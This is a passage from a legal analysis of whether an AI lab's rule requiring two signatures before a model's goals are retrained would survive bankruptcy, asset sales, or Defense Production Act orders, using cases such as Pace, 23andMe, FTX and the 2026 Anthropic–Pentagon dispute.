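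Delaware's bankruptcy court would probably strike down the trust's veto. In *Pace Industries* (2020), the veto belonged to investors who had paid about $37 million for 62.5% of a company's preferred stock and were not creditors. Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules that Bankruptcy Blocking Right in Debtor's Corporate Charter* (2020) reports that Judge Mary Walrath still held their charter veto void and declined to follow *Franchise Services*. She reasoned that, because the company was close to insolvency, the veto gave the investors a fiduciary duty to the other shareholders and to the creditors. A trust that had invested nothing would have a weaker case than they did. If it owed duties to creditors, it also couldn't use the veto simply to protect a training rule.

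Walrath ruled from the bench on the facts of one case, and another judge could decide differently. But Proskauer's *NYC Office Tower Ch. 11 Shines Light on Blocking Provisions* finds bankruptcy courts increasingly sceptical of such vetoes. The trust's veto would be more likely to hold in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, where *Franchise Services* binds the bankruptcy courts. A lab could file there only if it or an affiliate had a connection to one of those states, and a lab that wanted to escape the veto would file elsewhere.

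A lab could give the veto to an independent director instead. Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which the owner of a Chicago building filed for bankruptcy without the consent of the independent manager that its lender had required. The judge dismissed the case and upheld the consent requirement because the manager had explicit fiduciary duties to the company and its creditors. The same duties would limit a director's use of the veto at a lab. The Chicago company's agreement told its manager to consider only the economic interests of the company, its creditors and its members, and a director bound by those terms could not block a filing to save two signatures. Owners may also be able to replace a reluctant director. General Growth, a shopping-mall owner, replaced independent directors at several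 subsidiaries less than 30 days before those subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the court found no bad faith.

Even a valid veto blocks only a bankruptcy filing by the company itself. Three creditors with undisputed unsecured claims totaling about $21,000 can generally file against a company, and a large lab would have far more than three creditors. Staying out of bankruptcy might not protect the rule either, since a lender whose loan is secured by the weights could seize and sell them under state law.

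### How a plan can cancel the trust's share

A Chapter 11 plan sorts creditors and shareholders into classes and states what each class will receive. Classes that would lose something vote on the plan, but the Bankruptcy Code counts a class that gets nothing as having voted no. The judge can approve the plan over a class's objection if at least one affected class of creditors accepts it and the plan is fair to the classes that refused. Among other things, fairness generally requires that shareholders keep nothing because of their shares unless the creditors above them are paid in full or agree.

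Under these rules, a plan can cancel every old share, including a trust's special share, and give the creditors new ones. The trust could argue that its power to elect directors has a value of its own, but because its share carries no economic rights, it would have no obvious sum to claim when even the ordinary shares are worthless.

The charter clause in the example rule wouldn't prevent this. The Code lets a plan amend a charter and cancel securities despite other law to the contrary, and Delaware's corporation statute lets a company carry out a confirmed plan without further votes by directors or stockholders. The wording that protects a class from changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" helps in a friendly takeover, but in bankruptcy a federal court order replaces the vote that the clause was meant to control.

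Section 1123(a)(6) of the Code makes it harder to issue the trust an equivalent share afterwards. A plan must add a ban on issuing non-voting equity securities to the company's charter and distribute voting power appropriately among the classes of stock that have votes. A company owned by its former creditors would have to explain why one share with no money at stake should elect most of its directors. The ban would also prevent a plan from issuing more stock like Anthropic's Class N, which has almost no votes.

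Courts have allowed some unusual arrangements. Tseng's *The Bankruptcy Voting Rights Act* describes *Acequia* (1986), a case about an Idaho family land company whose two owners had divorced and split the shares equally. The plan took away the shareholders' right to elect directors and let the remaining directors fill vacancies. The appeals court held that section 1123(a)(6) bars a company from issuing new non-voting stock but not from keeping what it already has. It warned against lightly removing a shareholder's vote, but approved the plan because one owner had mismanaged the company and joint control would have led to deadlock.

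A lab's trustees could cite *Acequia* to show that a board need not answer to shareholders in the usual way. They could also cite section 1123(a)(7), which requires the method of choosing directors to be consistent with public policy and the interests of creditors and shareholders. No court has had to decide whether "public policy" includes AI safety. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes in an article on choosing directors that the parties usually settle such questions by agreement, so there are few decisions. The trust's survival would therefore depend mostly on bargaining. Creditors might keep it if large customers would otherwise leave, but they could also treat it as a cost.

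### What the estate owns

Most writing on AI companies in bankruptcy comes from lawyers who advise lenders and buyers, and it starts with which assets can be sold. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* predicts that model weights will count mainly as trade secrets, if the law protects them at all. To qualify, the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, but failing companies often cut security spending and staff. The estate therefore has a financial reason to keep some of the controls in the example rule until a sale closes, because records of who had access to the weights help prove that they were secret. It has no such reason to keep the requirement that two people approve a change in the model's goals.

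The model may also depend on training data licensed from other companies. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* finds that courts have not decided whether a model remains usable if those licences end. A buyer that keeps using a model trained on unlicensed data may itself infringe copyright, even if the sale order frees it from claims over the seller's past conduct. Baker Donelson notes that a model can lose most of its value if key engineers leave or newer models overtake it. This risk pushes an estate towards a quick sale, which leaves less time to negotiate over training rules.

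Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026) found "virtually no bankruptcy cases of AI assets" to guide the courts. The best-known case is that of Builder.ai, which promised to build apps with AI, and it largely concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated its technology. Chafetz and colleagues discuss companies that adapt someone else's model or rent access to one, but expressly leave out companies that both develop a model and provide it to others, as a frontier lab does. None of these four works discusses what would happen to a rule about who may retrain a model.

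They also point out that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge the company's property rights, so an estate can't sell weights that somebody else owns. If a trust owned the weights and licensed them to the lab, the estate would hold only the licence. Federal law generally prevents the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence from passing it to a buyer without the owner's consent. Morgan Lewis explain that in the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, a bankrupt company may not be able to keep such a licence even for its own use unless the owner agrees. The trust could then refuse any buyer that rejected the two-signature requirement.

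That is much stronger than a charter veto, but its strength depends partly on whether copyright or patent law protects the weights, because a licence of trade secrets may be easier to transfer. The estate could also sue to recover the weights if the lab moved them to the trust for too little in return while it was insolvent. The Code covers transfers made in the two years before the filing, and state law often goes back four years. A lab that wanted this protection would therefore have to arrange it while its finances were sound.

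### Selling the weights free and clear

If the estate does own the weights, it can sell them under section 363 of the Code, usually by auction. A first bidder agrees on a price, others may outbid it, and a judge approves the winner after a hearing. The sale can close within a few months, long before anyone has agreed on a plan.

Section 363(f) lets the estate sell assets free of other people's interests in them. *Use, Sale or Lease of Assets or Property*, a chapter for bankruptcy practitioners, lists the five grounds, any one of which is enough:

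- Other law allows a sale free of the interest.
- The holder of the interest consents.
- The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the asset.
- There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
- A court could make the holder accept money instead.

The example rule sits in the lab's documents and isn't an interest in the weights, so the estate has nothing to remove and the buyer need not adopt the rule. The trust could try to attach the rule to the weights by contract and argue that its right follows them. The last ground would then be the main danger, because if a court could compensate the trust with money for losing the right, it could let the buyer take the weights free of that right. The trust would need to show that money could not replace performance, and even then the buyer could dispute that a promise about training is an interest in property.

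A charter clause requiring the trust's consent to any transfer of the weights would at least give the trust grounds to challenge a sale in court. But the clause resembles the vetoes over bankruptcy filings, and a judge who had struck down one of those would be unlikely to let a shareholder with no money at stake block the only sale that could pay the creditors.

A lender whose loan is secured on the weights can bid for them with the debt it is owed instead of cash, so an $8 billion loan would allow a bid of up to $8 billion without cash. Objectors to a sale have to act quickly, because an appeal generally can't undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court paused the sale first.

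Jimerson Birr's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) points out that, even after a sale order, a buyer's right to use data may still depend on privacy policies, contracts, regulation and other people's rights. Frontier-AI statutes would also apply to a large enough buyer, but the seller's private rule would not.

### A $10 billion bid and a $12 billion bid

Suppose two companies bid for a bankrupt lab's weights and business. One offers $10 billion and promises to keep the example rule. The other offers $12 billion and will drop it. The estate's managers must seek the highest or otherwise best offer, and what "best" means depends on how much the lab owes. Leaving aside secured debts and the costs of the case, the results would be:

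| What the lab owes | $10 billion bid, rule kept | $12 billion bid, rule dropped |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Creditors get 67 cents per dollar | Creditors get 80 cents per dollar |
| $15 billion, plus $3 billion to customers if the rule goes | Creditors get 67 cents per dollar | Creditors get 67 cents per dollar |
| $8 billion | Creditors get everything; $2 billion is left for shareholders | Creditors get everything; $4 billion is left for shareholders |

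If the debts are $15 billion, the creditors would recover $2 billion less from the lower bid, and they never agreed to take that loss for the sake of the rule. The managers would find it very hard to recommend that bid on safety grounds alone.

The $3 billion in the middle row is damages claims from customers whose contracts promised that the rule would stay. If the higher bidder won't take on those contracts, the customers can claim against the estate, and they are paid from the same money as other creditors. The other creditors then do equally well under either bid, so the managers can accept the lower one. This is a good reason to put a training rule into large customers' contracts. But the customers would have to prove real losses, and $3 billion is a generous guess.

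Certainty matters as well. Suppose the $10 billion bid is sure to close, while the $12 billion bidder is foreign and needs the government's approval. If that sale failed, the estate would have to find another buyer at perhaps $7 billion. Where *p* is the chance of approval, the two bids are worth the same when:

12*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 10

This gives *p* = 0.6. If the managers think approval is less likely than that, they should take the lower bid on financial grounds alone.

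If the debts were only $8 billion, the $10 billion bid would repay the creditors in full, and the choice of buyer would affect the shareholders instead. Directors of a public benefit corporation would then have more room to prefer that bid, as they might in an ordinary sale, although the judge would still have to approve it. In 1997, a federal court in New Jersey let a bankrupt nonprofit hospital operator consider its charitable mission as well as price when choosing a buyer. However, the operator's assets were already dedicated to charity, unlike those of most AI labs.

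Either choice would bring objections. The creditors' committee would attack the lower bid. The trust could oppose the higher one as a shareholder, and the auditor could do so as a creditor if the lab owed it money. The US trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, can also be heard, and state attorneys general often appear where they think a sale would break the law. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, anyone whom a Chapter 11 case might directly and adversely affect has a right to be heard. Users of the model might try to rely on that right, but it would not let them veto the sale.

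The most dependable way to object would be to offer money. A foundation, a large customer or a government that valued the rule could add $2 billion to the lower bid, and the estate's managers would then have no financial reason to refuse that bid.

### Contracts the estate can drop

Under section 365, whoever runs the estate can keep or reject the lab's contracts that both sides still have to perform. They can keep a useful contract if they make good any defaults, and can often transfer it to the buyer. If they reject a burdensome one, the rejection counts as a breach that happened just before the filing, so the other side becomes an unsecured creditor.

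If an auditor's contract to receive the training log were rejected, the auditor would stop receiving log entries. If it lost $2 million in fees and unsecured creditors got 67 cents on the dollar, it would be paid about $1.3 million.

But the auditor wouldn't have to return the entries it already held. In *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), a sportswear maker licensed its trademarks to another company, then went bankrupt and rejected the licence. It argued that the other company could no longer use the trademarks. The Supreme Court disagreed, because rejecting a contract breaches it but doesn't cancel it. A company that breaks a licence agreement outside bankruptcy can't take back the rights it granted, and rejecting the agreement in bankruptcy doesn't let it do so either.

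*Mission Product* protects what a training rule has already given outsiders much better than what the rule still requires the lab to do. A promise not to start a training run without two signatures is harder to classify. Courts have disagreed on the similar question of whether a promise not to compete can still be enforced by injunction after the contract is rejected in bankruptcy. Even if a court did enforce the two-signature promise, its order would bind only the bankrupt lab, and by then the buyer would have the model.

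A lab could use the protection for completed transfers by giving an outsider a copy of the model before insolvency. Baker Donelson recommend that customers consider putting weights in escrow with a neutral holder, who releases them if the supplier becomes insolvent. Section 365(n) lets a licensee of trade secrets and some other intellectual property keep its rights after the estate rejects the licence, and a free-and-clear sale generally can't remove those rights. If the trust had a licence to the last approved version of the weights, it could keep a model with the old goals and compare its behaviour with that of the buyer's version. The trust still couldn't stop the buyer from retraining the version it bought. A second copy would also give thieves another target and probably lower the price the estate could get.

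### Public duties that survive a filing

Bankruptcy changes what a company owes to private parties much more than what it owes to the public. Under 28 U.S.C. 959(b), a trustee or debtor in possession must run the business in line with valid state law, just as an owner would. A bankrupt lab that kept training models in California would therefore still have to follow SB 53, the state's frontier-AI law, and, as that law requires, its own published safety framework. If that framework contained the example rule, the estate's managers would have to get the two signatures until they amended the framework.

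This protection has two weak points. Many courts apply section 959(b) only while someone is operating the business, so it may not bind a trustee who is merely selling assets. A failing lab's revenue might also fall below the $500 million at which SB 53's main duties begin.

The Supreme Court further protected public safety in *Midlantic* (1986), holding five to four that a bankruptcy trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A bankrupt waste-oil company had left contaminated oil at its sites, and the trustee wanted to abandon property that would cost more to clean up than it was worth. If a state required companies to keep dangerous model weights secure, a trustee who ran out of money probably couldn't leave them on an unguarded server. But the Court kept the exception narrow and excluded speculative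 future harm, so it would be hard to apply to the risk that a later owner might train a model to be disloyal, even if a state had passed a law on the subject.

Regulators are also exempt from much of the automatic stay. They can continue a case that enforces their police or regulatory powers and can obtain an injunction, but they can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. If OpenAI went bankrupt, California could probably continue its suit over the Hugging Face attack but would have to wait with other creditors for any penalties. The exemption doesn't cover lawsuits brought by a trust or an auditor.

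Bankruptcy law also gives nonprofits special protection. Sections 363(d) and 541(f) of the Bankruptcy Code require a bankrupt nonprofit to follow the state laws that would otherwise restrict transfers of its property, and a plan must comply with those laws too. Creditors can't force a nonprofit into bankruptcy. These rules would have protected OpenAI if it had failed in its early years, when it was only a nonprofit. Its main business is now in a for-profit company, so the limits would cover the nonprofit's own property, such as its shares in that company, but not model weights the company owned. A plan for the company could cancel those shares.

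### How 23andMe's privacy promise survived

The genetic-testing company 23andMe held the DNA data of about 15 million customers when it filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025. In its privacy statement, the company had warned that it might transfer their information in a bankruptcy, but promised that the statement would still apply to the data afterwards.

Congress had given that kind of promise some legal force. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission objected when Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer records that it had promised never to share. The Code now restricts such sales. Jimerson Birr's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) explains that if a company's policy prohibits transferring personal information to unrelated companies, the estate can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the judge approves the sale after a consumer privacy ombudsman has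 been appointed and the judge finds that it wouldn't violate other law.

The ombudsman is an independent person who investigates the sale and can speak at the hearing. Under the Bankruptcy Code's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* section, the ombudsman may report to the judge on matters such as the company's privacy policy and what customers could lose. Spencer Fane notes that the ombudsman can't veto the sale.

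In the 23andMe case, an ombudsman took part, the Federal Trade Commission urged the company to honour its promises, and more than two dozen states went to court to stop it from selling genetic data without customers' express consent. Well over a million customers asked the company to delete their data. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million offer. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million and won a final round. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies, keep customers' right to delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June, over the objections of a few remaining states.

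Baker Donelson draws two lessons from the judge's reasoning. The first is that state privacy laws continue to apply in bankruptcy. The states won that argument but did not stop the sale, because the judge found that it complied with their laws. The second is that only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the filing counts, not other statements on the company's website.

The case is weaker evidence for mission protection than it seems. The bidder with the strongest links to the company's promise also offered $49 million more, so the judge didn't have to decide what privacy was worth to the creditors. Regeneron had also promised to follow the privacy policies.

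A training rule would lack most of these protectors. The special limits cover information that identifies individual consumers, not promises about who may change a model's goals. No official has the job of telling a bankruptcy judge what the public might lose if a model were retrained to serve different interests. Users can delete their account data, but they can't avoid the effects of a retrained model, especially if other people use it to make decisions about them. A state attorney general could object to a sale, but would need to identify a law that the sale violated.

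A lab could bring a small part of its rule within the existing protection by promising in its privacy policy never to transfer users' conversations to anyone who trains models without two independent signatures. The estate would then have to go through the ombudsman process before selling those conversations to a buyer who refused to require the signatures. The buyer could still take the weights without the conversations.

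Congress would have to create anything broader, and it has more than once provided for someone to speak for people other than creditors. When a hospital or other health-care business goes bankrupt, the court normally orders the appointment of an ombudsman for its patients. An ombudsman for an AI model could examine the training log and tell the judge what each bidder planned to change. The 23andMe case suggests that this would help most when a bidder was already willing to pay to keep the rule.

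### When the investor fails: FTX and Anthropic

A lab's investor can also go bankrupt. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before they collapsed in November 2022. Anthropic was financially healthy and its model weights never entered the bankruptcy estate, but the estate's managers had to sell the shares to repay FTX's customers and other creditors.

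The FTX bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares with the court's approval in two rounds in 2024, for about $884 million in March and $452 million in June. The largest buyer in the first round was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which agreed to pay about $500 million. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The Abu Dhabi purchase came more than a year before Dario Amodei's memo about Middle Eastern capital.

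The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares did not change who controlled the company, because the shares had no votes. If they had carried board seats or a veto over new funding, the buyers might have acquired those powers too. A lab can limit this risk by restricting transfers of its shares. A bankruptcy estate generally has to respect a restriction that applies to every sale, but not one that takes effect only because the holder is bankrupt.

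A funder's failure can also affect the bodies that oversee a lab. FTX's estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, concerning the $6.5 million the group received from FTX in 2022. Anthropic had given FTX shares in return for its money, and that exchange makes an investment harder for an estate to recover than a gift. An auditor or trust that lived on donations would have given nothing in exchange, so it could have to repay a failed donor when the lab was also short of money.

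## Orders under the Defense Production Act

The federal government can give orders even to a financially secure lab with patient investors and no prospective buyer. The broadest law it can use is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of others and direct the allocation of goods and services for national defense. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which wanted to keep two limits on how the military could use Claude.

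### What the president can order

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three remaining parts of the Act. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to get companies to produce more. Title VII contains definitions and some general powers. The Act also once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

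Many recent uses of the Act have given companies help they wanted. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 the president used the Act to let munitions makers cooperate under voluntary agreements.

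Title I also covers companies that don't want the work. Its most common tool is the rated order, which a supplier must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders, subject to listed exceptions. Suppose a lab can supply 100 units of computing capacity a day and has promised 95 of them to customers. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 20 units, the lab must supply all 20, which leaves 80 for its other customers, 15 fewer than it promised them.

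Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who receives them and on what conditions, if he thinks national defense calls for it. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since, according to the former military appeals judge James Baker, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the analysis the day after the Pentagon made its threat.

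The statute requires a finding of scarcity only when the president uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service lists the finding among the conditions for using Title I. An order to one lab on behalf of one customer probably wouldn't need that finding.

Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. In January 2024, the government was preparing to collect the safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, but the power remains. It extends to records that other people hold, so the government could try to get a lab's training log from the outside auditor.

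Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a lab that ignored the court would be in contempt.

### The shield for companies that obey

A company that gives government orders priority may have to break its promises to others. Section 707 of the Act therefore protects it from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

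In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the Act's liability shield could cover delays caused by the government's informal requests as well as its formal orders. McDonnell Douglas had delivered about 90 jets late, partly because the government wanted military orders filled first during the Vietnam War. The court overturned a jury award of about $24.5 million to Eastern.

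The Act's liability shield greatly weakens a training rule in a contract. Suppose a lab promises its customers that nobody will change its model's goals without two signatures, and agrees to pay them $3 billion if it breaks the promise. The prospect of paying that much gives the lab a strong reason to resist pressure to change the model. But if the pressure comes as an order under the Act, the lab can obey and owe its customers nothing, even if it thinks the order is unlawful and a court later agrees.

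Customers can still reserve a contractual right to cancel if the model's goals change, since section 707 of the Act protects the lab from damages but doesn't oblige anyone to keep buying. The lab would have to absorb the lost business, because the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 doesn't make the government repay companies' losses.

An auditor could also ask a court to stop the training run before it starts, because the Act's liability shield mentions damages and penalties but not injunctions. A court wouldn't make the lab disobey a valid order, so it would first have to decide whether the order was valid. This might let an outsider contest the order even when the lab had decided to comply.

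### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The annual defense act of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

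Congress then renewed the Act for ten weeks in a stopgap spending law. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed only the expiry date, to December 11, 2026. The stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The Act was therefore still in force, with its powers unchanged, at the start of December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, but The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed the deadline as unresolved on December 3. A new stopgap would have to renew the Act as well as fund the government. The shield would survive a lapse of Title I, because the Congressional Research Service's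 *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the shield's section among the few that don't expire.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, and in June Representative Warren Davidson proposed it as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The bill had no Senate counterpart as of August.

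The new limit would give a lab only modest protection. Presidents declare national emergencies easily and often keep them in force for years, so the lab would have to argue that the order it received was unrelated to the emergency the president cited. The changes to Title I also leave open whether the president can make a company create a new product, which is the main legal question about retraining.

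### The ultimatum of February 2026

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic was one of four US companies that signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The department originally accepted the restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts include terms allowing "any lawful use".

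Anthropic asked to keep two exceptions, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons and called the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. More reliable models could eventually remove the objection to weapons, but not the objection to surveillance.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, and threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday, February 27, President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. The designation led to lawsuits with mixed results. The government does not appear to have issued the threatened order under the Act, so no court has ruled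 on whether it would have been lawful.

Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile the two threats, since the government treated Anthropic as a security risk in one and its technology as essential to national defense in the other. The government could reply that both can be true, and that it has most reason to want control over an essential product when it doesn't trust the supplier. But Harris and Cho report that the government had other suppliers, and by May 1 had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

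The government may not need a valid order to make a lab comply. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage", and notes that other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic didn't give in to the threat, but a lab that depended on federal customers or couldn't afford months of litigation might have.

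### What the government would have to show

The Pentagon might want three different things from a lab: its existing model ahead of other customers, the same model without contractual limits, or a retrained model. For any of them, a lawful order depends on four premises:

1. The Act covers what the government is asking for.
2. The Act lets the president require this company to supply it.
3. No exception in the regulations applies, or the Commerce Department has overridden the exception.
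4. The Constitution doesn't forbid the order.

The premises are much easier to establish for a place at the front of the queue than for a retrained model:

| Premise | Existing model first | No contractual limits | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the Act | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a service |
| Power to require it | Clear | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Exception in the regulations | Usually none | The supplier's regular terms of sale | A service the supplier doesn't perform |
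| Constitutional objection | Weak | Fairly weak | Serious, but unsettled |

The exceptions come from the Commerce Department's regulations, because presidents have put that department in charge of most industrial goods and services under Title I. The Pentagon can place rated orders within Commerce's system, but would need Commerce to override an exception for it. This is a legal requirement, but it offers little protection because both departments answer to the same president.

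### The existing model, ahead of other customers

A lab that sells access to its model can't easily argue that an order for the same access falls outside the Act. Rozenshtein calls the power to place such orders well established and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. The lab can charge its normal price and apply its normal terms, but it can't treat a rated order worse than a comparable one from another customer.

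The regulations offer some protection for unreleased models. A supplier may reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use if it hasn't filled any orders for that item in the past two years. A lab could use this exception to withhold a powerful model that it ran only internally, unless Commerce told it to accept the order.

None of this affects the example rule, because moving the government to the front of the queue doesn't require a training run.

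### The same model without contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was most likely demanding that the Pentagon receive Claude with the same weights and training, but under a contract that no longer prohibited autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The government's simplest argument is that the product stays the same and only the terms change. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. It could also cite the regulations, which let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

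The government has two good replies. The first is that Anthropic has already changed its terms for the government. Since 2024 it has allowed some agencies to use Claude for work that its general policy restricts, such as analysing foreign intelligence. This makes it easier to argue that the limits are a negotiating position and not regular terms of sale. The second is that Commerce can direct the company to accept the order even if the limits are regular terms.

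In January 2001 the government used the Act, together with a natural gas law, to override suppliers' objections and make them keep delivering gas to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility they feared wouldn't pay. The suppliers did not, however, object to how the utility would use the gas.

If the priority power didn't work, the government could turn to allocation, where the statute lets the president set "conditions". Anthropic's best answer is again in the regulations, under which the government should use allocation only when the priority power can't secure enough supply or would seriously disrupt the economy. A lab can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle, so a dispute over terms isn't a shortage in the ordinary sense. The government could reply that this limit isn't in the statute and is Commerce's own policy, which Commerce can change.

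According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side's argument was a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right, although a court might hesitate to read the power so broadly when presidents have hardly used it for 70 years.

A new contract wouldn't break the example rule either, since the rule covers only training. But it might not give the Pentagon what it wanted, because a model trained to refuse a task may keep refusing after the contract permits the task. The government could ask the lab to change the model's standing instructions or to switch off separate filters that block some requests, and the example rule wouldn't cover either change. If the model still refused, the government's next demand would be to retrain it.

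### An order to retrain the model

The government can make a respectable case from the text of the Act that it may order Anthropic to retrain Claude. The definition of "services" includes work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, and the president can designate a technology as critical, so retraining Claude could qualify. Title I lets the president require performance by anyone he finds "capable" of it, and Anthropic is plainly capable of retraining its own model.

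The lab's main objection is that being able to make something is different from selling it. Title I lets the president require a company to accept an order so that the order gets priority, which suggests that Congress was thinking about which orders companies fill first. Baker writes that if Congress had meant companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The definition of services doesn't settle whether companies must accept such contracts, because it only describes what a service is.

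Some federal agencies take the broader view. The government can also cite President Trump's use of the Act in March 2020 to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. GM was already preparing to build them with a medical company, so it had little reason to object and no court had to decide whether the order was lawful.

The regulations let a supplier reject an order for "a service not performed", so the strength of a lab's objection depends on what it has already sold. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models customised for national security agencies, and said the models refused less often when handling classified material. The government could argue that Anthropic already trains special versions for national security customers. Anthropic could answer that adapting a model to classified work is a different service from training it not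 to refuse mass surveillance work. A lab that had never sold customised training would have a stronger case for rejecting the order.

Anthropic could also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used it against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

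The government's best reply is that Congress wrote this Act to let presidents direct private industry, so officials aren't reading a surprising power into an unrelated law. An order to one company about one model is also much narrower than tariffs on most imports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security. The lab could answer that the court should consider the full power the government claims. If the Act covers retraining, the president could decide what goals every American AI developer trains into its models, and Congress has never debated that power.

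The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, including by writing new software. In one case, a New York magistrate judge refused to order Apple's help because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case against an AI lab because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the All Writs Act, which it used against Apple, fills gaps in courts' powers. The Apple dispute still suggests that judges are reluctant to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

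The lab has the better argument against forced retraining, mainly because the Act doesn't clearly cover products that a company has chosen not to make. But the lab might have to make that argument while already retraining the model. Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary order to stop the government. The lab would need to win before it delivered the retrained model. If it won later, it could go back to an earlier snapshot of the weights, but it might not be able to recover the government's copy.

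### Whether training is expression

The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices about what it will say, so an order to remove the model's limits would compel the company to express values it opposes.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court recognised that a social media company can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts, even if it uses an algorithm. A lab that writes a public document about its model's values and trains the model to follow them seems to make at least as deliberate a choice. But several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a company left the judgment to an AI tool. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against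 Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The government could also argue that much of what it wants from the model isn't speech. If a model steers a drone or selects targets, a limit on its behaviour looks more like a limit on a machine than on speech. Surveillance is a mixed case because a model may both sort people's records and write reports about them. The example rule's provision on whose orders a model follows is even harder to describe as expression, because it concerns who controls the system.

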